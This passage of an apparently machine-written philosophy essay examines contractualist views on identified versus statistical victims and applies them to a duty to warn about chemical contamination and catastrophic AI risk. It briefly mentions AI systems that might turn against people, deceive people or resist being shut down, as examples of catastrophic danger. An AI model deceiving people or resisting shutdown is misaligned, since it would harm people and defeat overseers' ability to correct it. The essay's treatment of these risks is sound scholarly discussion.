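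A story from the Second World War is meant to support the distinction, though Anatol Rapoport, who told it, could not vouch for it. Pilots at an Allied air base in the South Pacific had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. A proposed plan would have sent only half of them, with more bombs and too little fuel to return. This would have raised the overall survival rate to one half, but the pilots who flew would certainly have died, and the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as objectionable if every pilot took off without knowing which planes carried the bombs.

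That is less clear. Each pilot in the second version would rather face a 50% risk than a 75% one, and the plan would save more of them. The bioethicist Nir Eyal has suggested that people dislike the original plan because the commanders, not the enemy, would be killing the pilots. Steuwer answers that it would still be wrong to let the planes go if saboteurs had emptied their tanks. But readers who are less sure of this have little reason to give doomed victims so much priority.

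One might also worry that physical laws settle every outcome in advance. Steuwer replies that chance depends on the level at which we describe events. A minute difference in force may decide how a coin lands, but nobody can control a toss that precisely, so the result is still a matter of chance at the level of human choices. Traffic deaths, building accidents and falling debris are matters of chance in the same way. Each person's complaint about them is therefore tiny, and the activities that cause them can continue.

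Fatal allergies are different, because the people who will react badly are already susceptible. Someone with a nut allergy would have a full complaint against a maker who left the nuts off the label, even if neither of them knew about the allergy. Steuwer's view therefore also protects unidentified victims who are already susceptible, but it gives little protection to people who die by chance, even in large numbers. If the roulette wheel would kill ten Californians instead of one, Steuwer would still spin it to save Bob Johnson's leg, and would make an exception only if the number of deaths were high enough.

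### The gun and the box

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, keeps the ex post view but argues that it should favour people who are certain to exist. The argument rests on a choice between two actions, one of which somebody has to take:

- **Gun:** A person stands in front of a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers. Someone has already spun the cylinder. The action is to point the revolver at the person and pull the trigger once.
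- **Box:** There is a one in six chance that a closed box has a person inside. The action is to press a button that destroys the box and anyone in it.

Each action has a one in six chance of killing one person, so the expected loss from each is one-sixth of a death. Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss implies that neither is preferable, but Zameska thinks one must choose Box.

The reason involves what contractualists call standpoints, the general positions from which people can object to a principle. A standpoint represents real people whom we cannot identify. It has no interests of its own, so if nobody occupies it, we owe nobody a justification. Zameska calls a standpoint definite if we know that at least one person occupies it, and indefinite if we do not know whether anyone does. The person facing the revolver has a definite standpoint, while the standpoint of the person in the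 box is indefinite because there may be nobody in the box.

If the box is full, Zameska says, either choice is tragic but justifiable, because a real person on each side has a complaint about death. If the box is empty, destroying it wrongs nobody, but firing the revolver would endanger a real person for the sake of someone who does not exist. Choosing Box is therefore always justifiable, while choosing Gun is justifiable only if the box is full. Anyone who decided by tossing a coin would have a five in twelve chance of firing at a person to spare an empty box.

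This argument looks at what may be in the box but not at what may be in the chamber. If we consider both, there are four possibilities:

| Box | Chamber | Probability | Choosing Gun kills | Choosing Box kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Loaded | 1/36 | The person at gunpoint | The person in the box |
| Full | Empty | 5/36 | Nobody | The person in the box |
| Empty | Loaded | 5/36 | The person at gunpoint | Nobody |
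| Empty | Empty | 25/36 | Nobody | Nobody |

The table is symmetrical. In five of the 36 cases, firing kills someone to spare an empty box. In another five, destroying the box kills someone to spare a person the revolver could not have hurt. If complaints depend only on the harm people end up suffering, it is hard to see why the first mistake should be worse. Zameska would answer that the person at gunpoint is real whether or not the chamber is loaded, so we owe that person a justification. But if the chamber is empty, the person can complain only of having been put at risk, and complaints about risk belong to the ex ante view.

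### Objections that Zameska considers

Zameska points out that Steuwer's distinction between chance and ignorance does not separate the two cases, so it cannot explain the preference for Box. By the time anyone has to choose, the bullet is already in one of the chambers and the box is already full or empty. Even if a truly random device controlled the trigger, the person in front of the revolver would still exist, and so would still have priority over someone who may not.

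The distinction also differs from a dislike of concentrated risk. Suppose we must choose between a high risk to one person who may not exist and a low risk to each of many people who do. Someone who only wanted to spread risk out might choose the second, but Zameska sees a strong reason to choose the first.

Another objection is that a contractualist should judge rules instead of single choices. Over many such choices, a rule of tossing a coin would lead to as many deaths as a rule of always choosing Box. Zameska replies that only the rule of always choosing Box permits only acts that can be justified to the people affected. Some contractualists also think that a standpoint can matter whether or not anyone occupies it. Zameska answers that the theory is about relationships with real people, and nobody can have such a relationship with an unoccupied standpoint.

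In the most troubling objection, the box holds 100 people if it is full. Choosing Box then has an expected toll of almost 17 deaths, against one-sixth of a death for Gun, yet Zameska's reasoning still seems to favour Box. Zameska accepts that this is very implausible but blames contractualism's refusal to aggregate. The example also doesn't rescue the principle of equal treatment, because the expected losses are no longer equal. Both points are fair, but they leave open how much more a definite standpoint should count. Zameska suggests discounting a complaint by the chance that its standpoint is empty, so that a death in the box would count for one-sixth as much. A contractualist who let numbers count could then spare the 100 people, but Zameska leaves the details to future work.

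### Is anyone certain to be harmed in case B?

Zameska thinks the argument gives limited support to favouring identified victims. When rescuers hear a trapped miner knocking, they know there is somebody to save. Money for safer mines may protect people who would never have had an accident, so it may turn out that there was nobody to save. On this account, identification matters only as evidence that a real person needs help. A photograph or a name that makes a victim more vivid adds nothing if we already know there is a victim.

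Case B has a definite standpoint whether we describe it as that of a user exposed to the contaminant or that of a user who will die without a warning. Ten million actual people occupy the first, and Zameska treats small risks to many actual people in this way when discussing concentrated risk. The second is the standpoint of a statistical victim. Zameska generally calls such standpoints indefinite, but accepts that they are occupied when it is certain that some people will die. This is not quite certain in Case B, since there is a 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance that everyone survives, but rescuers are less certain of what they hear behind the rock.

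So Zameska's argument doesn't excuse the chemist's silence, and it gives no clear reason to put case A ahead of case B. At most, it might break a tie between them, because all 100 victims in A are certain to die without a warning, while in B there is about an even chance that there will be no 100th victim.

A better example of an indefinite standpoint is a walker who finds a rotten floor in an abandoned cottage that nobody may ever enter again. If someone is standing on another rotten floor nearby, and the walker has time to warn about only one floor, Zameska would have the walker shout to that person. This priority applies only when the walker can't give both warnings, and usually there is time to shout and then pin a note to the cottage door.

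In case C, the two descriptions lead to different answers. Ten million people are certainly at risk, but there is only a 1 in 100,000 chance that anyone will die. Whether catastrophic AI risk is more like Gun or Box depends on which description matters.

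## The view that help matters more for people whose chances are lowest

Anyone who gives identified victims priority over statistical ones has to say how much priority. Frick would rescue one trapped miner before making 100 others slightly safer, but turns to a second principle, about overall well-being, when the number of expected deaths is high enough. Stefánsson objects that Frick offers no principled way to weigh the two principles against each other, and proposes a single principle to cover both cases: an increase in someone's chance of survival has more moral value the lower that chance was.

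Many philosophers think a benefit matters more, morally, when it goes to someone who is worse off. Derek Parfit called this the priority view. Stefánsson similarly thinks that raising someone's chances matters more when they are lower to begin with. If Ann has a 50% chance of surviving the next year and Bob has a 60% chance, and a treatment could add ten percentage points for either of them, on this view it is better to treat Ann.

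### The mine in numbers

Let p be a person's chance of survival and f(p) the moral value of that person's having that chance. The value of a whole distribution of chances is the sum over everyone:

V = f(p₁) + f(p₂) + … + f(pₙ)

The function f increases with p, but at a decreasing rate. Someone who counts only expected deaths would use f(p) = p, so that each percentage point has the same value no matter who gets it. Stefánsson uses the square root as a simple illustration and doesn't claim that it is the right function.

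Suppose a rescue would raise the trapped miner's chance of survival from 0% to 100%. The gain is √1 − √0 = 1. The same money could instead raise the chances of 100 other miners from 90% to 91%. Each would gain √0.91 − √0.90, or about 0.0053, for a total of about 0.53. Both options save one life on average, but the rescue has nearly twice the value. The money would have to help about 190 such miners to match the value of the rescue.

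The identified miner gets a premium, but gains to enough other people can outweigh it. If safety work could raise the chances of 10 million miners from 80% to 90%, their total gain would be over 540,000, and the company should clearly choose the safety work. The premium also doesn't imply that the trapped miner's life is worth more than anyone else's, because raising a person's chance from 10% to 20% has the same value whoever that person is.

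The size of the premium depends on how safe the other miners already are:

| Other miners' chance of survival | How many must gain one percentage point to balance the rescue |
|---|---|
| 98% | 198 |
| 90% | 190 |
| 50% | 142 |
| 25% | 101 |
| 10% | 65 |

Stefánsson counts it as an advantage that, on this view, the extra weight given to identified victims shrinks when other people's chances are also low. Rich countries pay for dialysis even where prevention would avert more deaths for the same money. In a country where most people are in poor health, the people who would benefit from prevention have low chances too, so the view gives less reason to put dialysis patients first.

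The bottom row is harder to accept, because the priority is reversed there. Stefánsson considers an extreme version, a choice between saving one person from certain death and giving each of a million doomed people a one in a million chance of survival. With the square root, each of the million gains 0.001, for a total of 1,000, compared with 1 for the single person. Yet each option saves one life on average, and if the million chances are independent, there is a 37% chance that the second option saves nobody. A gentler curve would narrow the gap, but with any f that rises ever more slowly, the million still have the higher total.

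Stefánsson replies that this does not contradict the priority for identified victims, since all 1,000,001 people are already at high risk. That is true on the usual definition. Stefánsson also warns against ignoring tiny effects on very large numbers of people, but someone who raises the objection can accept that these effects count and still deny that they count for a thousand times more. Another way to answer the objection, which Stefánsson leaves open, is to combine the view with a limit on which claims can be added up.

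### Lotteries and objective chances

The same formula supports lotteries. If two patients will die without a kidney and only one is available, giving it to either of them produces a value of 1. Tossing a coin gives each a 50% chance, and together those chances are worth √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. This fits the common belief that a lottery is fairer than picking someone, even though one patient will live and one will die in either case.

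This view also conflicts with State Dominance, the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. The outcome is equally good whichever patient lives, so tossing a coin for the kidney should be no better than simply giving it to one of them. Stefánsson, in *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, rejects the principle for public decisions. Suppose Ann likes to gamble with her own well-being and Bell does not. One policy gives Ann an even chance of a well-being level of 30 or 70 and gives Bell a certain 50. The other gives Bell the gamble and Ann the certain 50. However the gamble turns out, the two policies produce the same pair of levels with the names exchanged, so an impartial official who accepts State Dominance has to be indifferent between them, even though both women prefer the first.

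This is a good reason to doubt the principle where people's attitudes to risk differ. It is a weaker reason to doubt it in the kidney lottery, where nobody's attitude to risk is at issue. Stefánsson thinks that once we allow one exception, it is hard to see why we should not allow another for unequal chances, but the second exception seems to need its own argument.

Stefánsson argues that although the losing patient's chance is zero again after the coin toss, this doesn't call for a second toss, because the first has already satisfied both patients' claims as well as anything could. A mine collapse, by contrast, gives the trapped miner a new claim. The family whose water turns out to be poisonous would also have a new claim.

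The view treats a better chance as itself good for a person, so chances can't just be estimates. If new evidence suggests that Daphne is more likely to survive than her doctors thought, she will welcome the news, but her situation was already that good. The chances must also lie between 0 and 1 even if physical laws determine every coin toss and rockfall. Stefánsson turns to a theory of "Humean chances" by the philosophers Roman Frigg and Carl Hoefer. On this theory, chances come from whichever set of rules best combines simplicity, strength and fit with what happens in the world. That set would include a rule that tossed coins have a one in two chance of landing heads, even if physical laws determine each toss.

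Using objective chances helps answer the objection that the view rewards ignorance. Imagine two vaccines that each kill one child. The first kills a child whom doctors have identified as having a rare gene, and the second kills a child at random. Stefánsson would pay something extra for the second. If chances depended on what the doctors knew, the doctors would also have a reason to pay an oracle not to tell them whom the second vaccine will kill. If chances are objective, the doctors can listen to the oracle, because every child really had the same chance, and they might be able to improve the rest of the life of the child who will die.

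For the same reason, the chemist in case B could not weaken the duty to warn by losing a list of the people the contaminant will kill. But if the contaminant kills only people with an undiscovered susceptibility, those 100 people arguably already have almost no chance of survival, and warning them matters as much as in case A. If it kills purely by chance, the warning matters less. As with the views of Steuwer and Hare, how much the warning matters depends on a fact the chemist may have no way to find out.

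### People who are already almost safe

In case A, a warning takes 100 people from certain death to safety, which is worth 100. In case B, it raises the chances of 10 million people from 99.999% to 100%. With the square root, each gains about 0.000005, so the total is 50. Someone who could give only one of the two warnings should therefore choose case A, unless case B involved about twice as many expected deaths. But the warning in case B is still worth as much as saving 50 people from certain death. Someone who accepts this view adds up the users' claims, which the ex ante contractualist refuses to do, and so would have little doubt that the chemist must give up $80,000 to warn them.

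That ranking of A above B may not hold after a change Stefánsson makes to answer another objection. In the case behind that objection, four people are in one lifeboat and one is in another, and there is time to reach only one boat. Most people would go straight to the four. Under the square root, the best choice is instead a lottery with a 94% chance of saving the four and a 6% chance of saving the one. With 99 people in the first boat, the lottery would still leave a 0.01% chance of letting all 99 drown to save one.

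Stefánsson responds that the value of an extra percentage point may start to rise again when someone is very close to certain survival, so going from 99% to 100% might be worth more than going from 59% to 60%. Officials would then have more reason to save the 99 for sure, and many people seem to value their own chances this way. But this view sometimes favours a person who is nearly safe over one in much greater danger, which Stefánsson admits may seem morally unappealing.

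Diffuse risks often fall in this range. All 10 million people in case B are more than 99% likely to survive even without the warning. Suppose f follows the square root up to 99%, and the last percentage point, from 99% to 100%, is worth 0.0065, slightly more than the step from 59% to 60%. If that value is spread evenly over the last point, the warning in case B is worth 65 instead of 50. If the last point is worth a little over 0.01, case B outweighs case A.

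Stefánsson says only that the rise should not be so steep that it gives certainty absolute priority or undermines the kidney lottery. The second limit is very loose, because the lottery would remain better than choosing a patient until the last percentage point was worth about 0.42, and case B would overtake case A well before then. So the view gives a trapped miner clear priority over miners in moderate danger, but it does not settle whether 100 people facing certain death should get a warning before 10 million people who each face a tiny risk.

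### Is it unfair for a few people to bear the danger?

Daniels considers concentrated risk unfair. As Żuradzki explains, Daniels also thinks the reason to help a person facing certain death gets stronger as the alternative risk is spread across more people. If we must choose between saving Alice from certain death and protecting a group that will otherwise lose one member, Alice's claim is stronger when the group has 100 members than when it has four.

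In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal says that Daniels, Frick and other philosophers are mistaken about this. Eyal argues that what happens to people can be fair or unfair but distributions of risk in themselves cannot, so "equalizing prospects lacks intrinsic worth". In a passage that Żuradzki quotes, Hare similarly says that somebody who dies is not significantly better off for having had a high chance of living.

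Stefánsson discusses at length an example of Eyal's, in which a power station worker notices during an air raid on a British city in the Second World War that someone forgot to dim a streetlamp. German pilots use lights as targets, so the people in the house beside it are in great danger. Turning off the lamp would be expensive. It would probably save them, but it wouldn't reduce the overall danger, because the city is so densely built that the bombs would hit another house instead.

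Stefánsson thinks there is still some reason to turn off the lamp, as long as it is not yet determined which other house will be hit. Part of the discomfort with doing so may come from the thought that the worker would be helping to kill somebody else. Stefánsson doubts that this explains all of the discomfort, and accepts that the view has a somewhat counterintuitive result here.

A warning could work like the switch. Suppose that telling a gunman's intended victim to stay at home would only lead the gunman to shoot a random stranger instead. On Stefánsson's view, there is some reason to give the warning because it evens out people's chances, while Eyal's view doesn't count that as a reason. Many people would want to warn the intended victim anyway, but perhaps because they think people are entitled to know about threats against them, regardless of how the danger is distributed.

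The intuition that we should rescue the trapped miner first may also come more from timing than from chances. Räsänen (2023), in *ICU triage decisions and biases about time and identity*, imagines a hospital with one ventilator. A hundred patients we know nothing about need it now, and Ann, whom we know something about, will need it in a few weeks. Räsänen expects most people to use it now, and concludes that they prefer saving someone sooner to saving someone identified. The example does not quite separate timing from identification, because the hundred patients are already at high risk and so count as identified victims, even without names.

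Another of Räsänen's cases is more convincing. An attacker will injure Ann at a later date, and tonight will injure the first passer-by in a red shirt, whoever that is. Räsänen would still keep the ventilator for tonight's victim. If that is right, a preference for acting sooner may partly explain the pull towards helping the trapped miner, who is in danger now, while the others will be in danger later. That preference would not give case A priority over case B if everyone in both cases would die on the same day.

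In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, Daniels (2012) recalls thinking at first that the tendency to favour identified victims could have no moral force. Arguments on both sides, some about consequences and some not, then persuaded Daniels that reasonable people can disagree. In one example, a man named Terry Q. lies injured in a wrecked car on a street corner, and traffic records make it predictable that someone else will be in a similar crash tomorrow. Even if reasonable people disagree about how much more is owed to Terry Q., officials have to set a budget, and Daniels asks how policy should take the disagreement into account.

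On warnings, Eyal and Daniels disagree mostly about whom to warn first. If the expected deaths are equal, Eyal's argument gives no reason to warn the few first just because their risk is concentrated, while Daniels would allow a reasonable official to do so. An agency with only one telephone line and one press office could adopt either order as a rule and publish it beforehand.

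## Whether a danger shared by everyone leaves no particular person at risk

In case C, 10 million people share a single 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that would kill them all. Anyone with a list of those people can therefore name the victims in advance. The contaminant in case B will almost certainly kill about 100 people, but nobody can name them beforehand. The danger in case C can still seem even less personal than the one in case B, because most likely nobody will die.

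If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, every person now alive would be a victim. Such a danger has no identified victim, since nobody is at higher risk than anybody else, but it still puts particular people at risk. We know who would die if the catastrophe happened, even though we don't know whether it will.

Suppose a mechanic knows there is a 1% chance that the brakes of a bus will fail on a mountain road and kill all 40 passengers. The danger singles out none of them, but that would be a poor excuse for not warning them. Each passenger could say, "You knew I might die and you didn't tell me." Although 8 billion people can't escape a shared danger the way passengers can get off a bus, each of them could make the same complaint.

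### A 1% chance that everyone dies

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive today, and that otherwise it will kill nobody. The 1% is only an illustration. The expected number of deaths is:

8,000,000,000 × 1/100 = 80,000,000

Someone who counts only expected deaths has as much reason to prevent this as to save 80 million people from certain death.

An ex ante contractualist considers the risk to each person and ignores how many people share it. Kelleher puts the risk of death from an average car trip at about 1 in 10 million, so a 1% chance of death is as dangerous as about 100,000 trips. At the illustrative $10 million per statistical death, removing that chance is worth $100,000 to each person, compared with $100 in case B, though the conversion is rougher for a risk this large. The chemist in case B could keep quiet to avoid losing $80,000. A researcher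 at an AI company who faced the same loss would have to speak, if speaking would remove the danger. The researcher is also one of the 8 billion people at risk, so would gain safety worth $100,000, which is more than the $80,000 loss.

Contractualists who judge complaints ex post find a much stronger duty in case B, where somebody will almost certainly die. But when everyone lives or dies together, the chance that somebody dies is the same as the chance that any given person dies. If these contractualists discount complaints for the chance that nobody will be harmed, as Otsuka does, they also arrive at 1%.

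Zameska discounts differently, and the result depends on whether the danger is more like Gun or like Box, where there may be nobody to harm. For people now alive it is like Gun, as if 8 billion people were standing in front of a revolver with one of its 100 chambers loaded. There may be nobody whom the catastrophe will kill, but there may also be nobody whom the bullet will kill, and Zameska doesn't discount the complaint of the person at gunpoint for that reason. Zameska tentatively suggests discounting a complaint only for the chance that nobody is there to make it, which would give each living person a full complaint about death. That proves too much, because a one in a billion risk to everyone would count just as heavily.

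With the square root that Stefánsson uses to value chances of survival, raising one person's chance from 99% to 100% is worth √1 − √0.99, or about 0.005. Doing this for 8 billion people is worth about 40 million, while saving 80 million people from certain death is worth 80 million. Saving people from certain death therefore counts only about twice as much per expected life saved. That difference could be a reason to choose one of two warnings that would save similar numbers, but it could hardly justify silence about the larger danger.

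Daniels's worry about concentrated risk is not a reason against warning here, because everyone bears the same risk. The warning also wouldn't move the danger from one house to another, as turning off the streetlamp does in Eyal's example. People could still object that a few companies profit from a risk everyone runs, but that objection is about who gets the benefits.

### How much difference one warning makes

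These figures assume that one warning would remove the whole danger, which is unlikely. A person's claim to protection depends on how much the warning would lower their risk, and that reduction can be tiny even when the risk is large.

| Effect of the warning on a 1% risk | Fall in each person's risk | Expected lives saved | Value to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes it | 1 in 100 | 80 million | $100,000 |
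| Lowers it to 0.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $1,000 |
| Removes one ten-thousandth of it | 1 in a million | 8,000 | $10 |

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* (2023) uses this point to argue that contractualists should generally give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets, before they give to work on preventing human extinction. The philosopher Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author wrote it for the research organisation. They argue in three steps:

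1. Contractualists should prevent a few grave harms before a great many trivial ones, as when they rescue Jones and interrupt the World Cup.
2. They should treat probabilities in the same way. If Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance, Amy's claim probably comes first, although helping the others would save two lives on average and helping Amy only half a life.
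3. Bednets lower some people's risk of death by much more than work on extinction lowers anyone's.

The third step depends on facts. Fischer and the co-author cite a common assumption that such work might reduce the risk by one basis point, or 1/10,000. They multiply this by the size of the risk, which gives the bottom row of the table. Taking a basis point to mean a hundredth of a percentage point gives the middle row, where each person's claim is a hundred times stronger. They also concede that work on AI "clearly beats" work on poverty, even for a contractualist, if extinction is likely enough and one's effect on it is large enough, but in 2023 they doubted that most people's estimates were that high.

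The argument also counts somewhat against bednets. A donor usually protects many people, each of whom was unlikely to die of malaria anyway. Fischer and the co-author accept that each person's risk may fall only slightly. A contractualist who compares claims one at a time might therefore have to pay for one dying patient's very expensive operation before buying any nets.

The argument is also about donations, whereas a researcher who tells a regulator about a dangerous AI system doesn't divert money from bednets. The claims of the people at risk only have to outweigh the burden of speaking, so even the $10 in the bottom row is enough to require the researcher to send an email.

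Suppose 10,000 researchers know about the danger, each could remove one ten-thousandth of it by speaking, and together they could remove it all. If we assess each researcher's choice separately, each may keep quiet, because the strongest complaint against any one person's silence is worth $10, which isn't enough to require someone to give up $80,000. But a rule that they must all speak would cost each of them $80,000 and give everyone, including the researchers, $100,000 worth of safety, so they would all be better off under it. As with the village doctors, contractualists who assess general rules will find a much stronger duty than those who assess single acts.

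### Saving fifty people on average, but probably nobody

In *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), the philosopher Emma Curran develops a version of the argument that also applies to ex post contractualists. She imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can fund either treatment for ten patients who will otherwise die or research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a 1 in a million chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all. Funding the research would halve that chance, saving 50 people on average.

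If the 100 million risks were independent, Arthur could tell the patients that about 50 other people would die if he spent the money on treating them. But the risk is shared, so there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die, and Arthur can be almost certain that nobody else will die because he chose the patients. Each of the 100 million has a complaint about death, but only at one two-millionth of its full strength, while the patients' complaints are almost undiscounted. In *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, Curran (2022) concludes that anyone who refuses to add complaints together must treat the patients, while anyone who adds them gets a combined complaint worth about 50 deaths and should choose the research.

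Curran argues that partial aggregation, which allows many fairly serious claims to outweigh a worse one, doesn't support the research. The argument uses a test based on the work of the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A smaller harm can count against a larger one only if a person would be allowed to avoid the smaller harm rather than spare someone else the larger one. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a road with poor visibility. He has to go and help, even though there is a very small chance that a car will kill him on the way. So a tiny risk of death can't count against a child's near-certain death, and neither can 100 million such risks.

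The test may give a different answer when the risk is larger. If one in every hundred people who crossed that road died, many of us would think Harry could stay on the pavement. Claims about a 1% chance of death would then pass the test, and we could add up 8 billion of them, though claims about a one-in-a-million chance would still fail. So even for a partial aggregationist, a great deal depends on how much of the danger a warning would remove.

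Curran also considers first asking whether the possible harms are serious enough to add up, and only then discounting them by their probability. Death from AI is as serious as death from illness, so the 100 million claims would count. Curran objects that this would forbid a convenient new flight path over an island with one inhabitant, however small the chance of a crash, because no passenger's saved time is comparable to a death. But partial aggregationists could let saved time count against a tiny risk of death, and tiny risks of death count against a certain death, without letting saved time count against a certain death. They already accept something similar about injuries, since enough broken fingers might outweigh a lost limb, and enough lost limbs might outweigh a death, though no number of broken fingers could outweigh a death.

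The conclusion is hardest to accept when the danger is familiar. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a city of 10 million people below a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. The government can pay either for an engineering project that would make the city safe or for treatment that would save one dying patient, Donald. The project would save 5,000 people on average but would most likely save nobody, so Curran's argument seems to favour Donald. Curran agrees that this is a serious problem for contractualists and suggests two replies.

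One reply is to judge whole programmes. A government that protects many cities from many hazards can expect to save lives eventually, even if each project probably won't. Curran admits that this doesn't help a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone, unless claims can be partly added up, and that it could justify useless projects because they belong to a useful programme. Curran also doubts that the reply covers catastrophes in the far future, because so many projects would be needed. With AI, it matters whether the danger comes once or recurs. If there is only one 1% chance of catastrophe, even a perfect programme has a 99% chance of saving nobody. If each year's new systems bring another 1% chance, the chance of catastrophe within 70 years is about 50%.

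Curran's other reply is about why a project will probably save nobody. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives when an earthquake comes, and their odds of saving anyone are low only because earthquakes are rare. Attempts to help people thousands of years from now have low odds because we have little control over what happens then, and waiting longer doesn't improve those odds. A warning to a regulator who can stop the release of a dangerous AI system is more like the buildings, while an essay that might influence how people govern AI centuries from now is more like the attempts to help people in the far future. Curran's explanation of why the claims are weak therefore fits distant generations better than the people in Arthur's country, who are alive today.

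### People who may never exist

Curran's main target is longtermism, the view that we should often do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the very far future. Its defenders Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected number of future people at 100 trillion or more, which they consider a conservative estimate. If we add up people's claims, the total for future people could far outweigh the total for the 8 billion alive now. Greaves and MacAskill think their view is compatible with many moral theories, but Heikkinen (2022) disputes this in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*.

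Future people resemble the person in Zameska's box, because we don't know whether they will exist. If we had to choose between warning about today's danger and giving a warning that could only help people who may never be born, Zameska's argument would favour the living, as long as the possible harms were equal. The case for future people is even weaker when the danger is extinction. Destroying the box kills somebody if it is full, but if everyone dies in a catastrophe, the people who would have been born later never exist, so there is nobody to complain.

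Rethink Priorities gives another reason why the claims of possible children are weak. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so a single couple has about 700 quadrillion possible pairings. Any particular possible child will almost certainly never exist, and so has almost no claim to anything.

Contractualists could instead say that we owe a justification to whoever turns out to be alive. Fischer and the co-author reject this because contractualism is supposed to explain why people care about morality, and most people don't care about justifying themselves to the far future. That seems too quick. If a company buries poison that will leak in 150 years, the people who drink it will have a serious complaint, and it would be strange to answer that each of them was unlikely to be born. Zameska's standpoints also represent real people whom we can't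 yet identify, so they can include whoever drinks the water.

### If the probability only measures ignorance

Steuwer discounts a person's complaint when there is an objective chance that the harm won't happen, but not when people merely don't know whether it will. Suppose an AI company has finished training a system, and whether it will turn against people depends on features it already has. The 1% then reflects only people's ignorance. All 8 billion people have a full complaint if the system is dangerous, because they are doomed unless somebody stops its release, and nobody has any complaint if it is safe.

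In Dust, by contrast, somebody in California certainly has the fatal predisposition, so a full complaint exists. The researcher deciding whether to warn about the AI system doesn't know whether one exists. The researcher could give the possible complaint its full weight, but that would also rule out riding in any lift whose cable might already be faulty. Counting it at 1% instead leads back to the ex ante figure. So Steuwer's distinction may matter very little when we don't know whether there is a victim, even though it matters a great deal when we know there is one but not who it is.

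What the warning should recommend could still depend on whether the danger can be tested for in advance. We can learn the result of a coin toss only by waiting for it, but an inspector can test a system that already exists. If a cheap test would show whether the system is dangerous, there is a strong case for warning the people able to run it, and for delaying the system's release until they have.

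Some of the danger probably depends on objective chance at the level of human choices, such as whether an operator makes a mistake or a rival company cuts corners. Estimates of the danger reflect both this chance and ignorance. People who understand how a coin works agree on its odds, so the wide disagreement among researchers suggests that much of the uncertainty in their estimates comes from ignorance.

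### Which disagreements turn on facts

Two people with the same moral theory can disagree about whether a researcher must speak, because they disagree about the size of the danger or the effect of a warning. Nobody can measure the chance of extinction by counting past cases. Tests of whether AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down, and records of near misses, can only strengthen or weaken the support for an estimate. The effect of warnings is easier to study. Historians and political scientists can examine how often regulators and company boards changed course after an industry insider spoke up, and why. Engineers may be able to find out whether a danger is already built into a system or will arise again with each new one.

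We can't settle by measurement whether to add up 8 billion small claims when most likely nobody will die. Philosophers test such principles against cases, and the volcano is a good one because people's opinions about AI can't influence their answer. Anybody who would protect the city and let Donald die has to accept that the residents' claims add up, or find another explanation, as Curran tries to do. Curran is not sure that any theory can consistently permit work on catastrophic risks and forbid letting a train run over a man to spare its passengers a delay.

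A researcher deciding whether to warn about a danger to everyone alive can usually leave open the theoretical question of whether possible people have claims. The 80 million expected deaths among the living already make a very strong case for speaking, and counting future people could only strengthen it.

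## Whether people respond more to identified victims

Philosophers mostly agree that people feel drawn to help identified victims, whether or not they think those victims should have priority. Small experiments in the 2000s seemed to confirm this. Larger ones have mostly found that donors give about as much to a statistical victim as to an identified one. Donors do respond strongly to related features of a danger, such as the share of a group it threatens.

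### The early experiments

Identification is hard to test by itself, because a name or a photograph also reveals a victim's sex, age or looks, and donors may respond to those. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by revealing nothing about the recipient and varying only whether the recipient had already been chosen.

In one laboratory experiment, 76 students each started with $10 in paper tokens, and those who drew a losing card had the money taken away. Students who kept their $10 could share it with a loser. Some drew their partner's number just before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterwards. Nobody learned who their partner was. Students who drew the number before deciding gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it afterwards.

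Small and Loewenstein then paid 234 people at the airport and shopping centres in Pittsburgh $5 each to fill in a survey. Each person also received a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes for poor families. The letter described four families and said either that the charity had already chosen which of them would get the next house or that it would choose later. It never identified the chosen family. People gave $2.93 on average if told that the charity had already chosen and $2.33 if told that it would choose later.

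These experiments isolate the effect of identification cleanly, but they don't test how people respond to risk. The losing students had already lost their money in both versions of the game, and all four families already needed a home. Only the choice of whom to help was still open. In case B, by contrast, nobody knows whom the contaminant will kill.

Kogut and Ritov's *The "identified victim" effect* (2005) compared appeals for one sick child with appeals for eight, with and without the children's names, ages and pictures. A single identified child attracted considerably more money than a single unidentified one, but identifying all eight children made little difference. If that is right, the 100 identified people in case A might not attract much extra sympathy.

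The best-known experiments use the story of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each for a survey and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some saw Rokia's picture and read that she faced severe hunger, while others read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. The average donation was $2.83 among those who read about Rokia and $1.17 among those who read the statistics.

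Half of the participants first read a short lesson on how people usually react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. The lesson almost closed the gap by reducing the average gift to Rokia to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26.

In a further experiment with 99 people, it made no difference whether the lesson was phrased as giving "more" to identified victims or "less" to statistical ones. In another, with 159 people, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. In the last, 165 people did a short exercise before reading the appeal. Those who had done arithmetic gave Rokia an average of $1.19, and those who had described their feelings gave her $2.34. The exercise made little difference to gifts for statistical victims. Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought weakens sympathy for identified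 victims without creating any for statistical ones.

But the two appeals differed in much more than identification. One had a picture, a story and a promise that the money would go to Rokia. The other listed several crises so large that $5 could hardly affect them. Someone who gave more to Rokia may have thought the money would do her more good.

### Larger experiments

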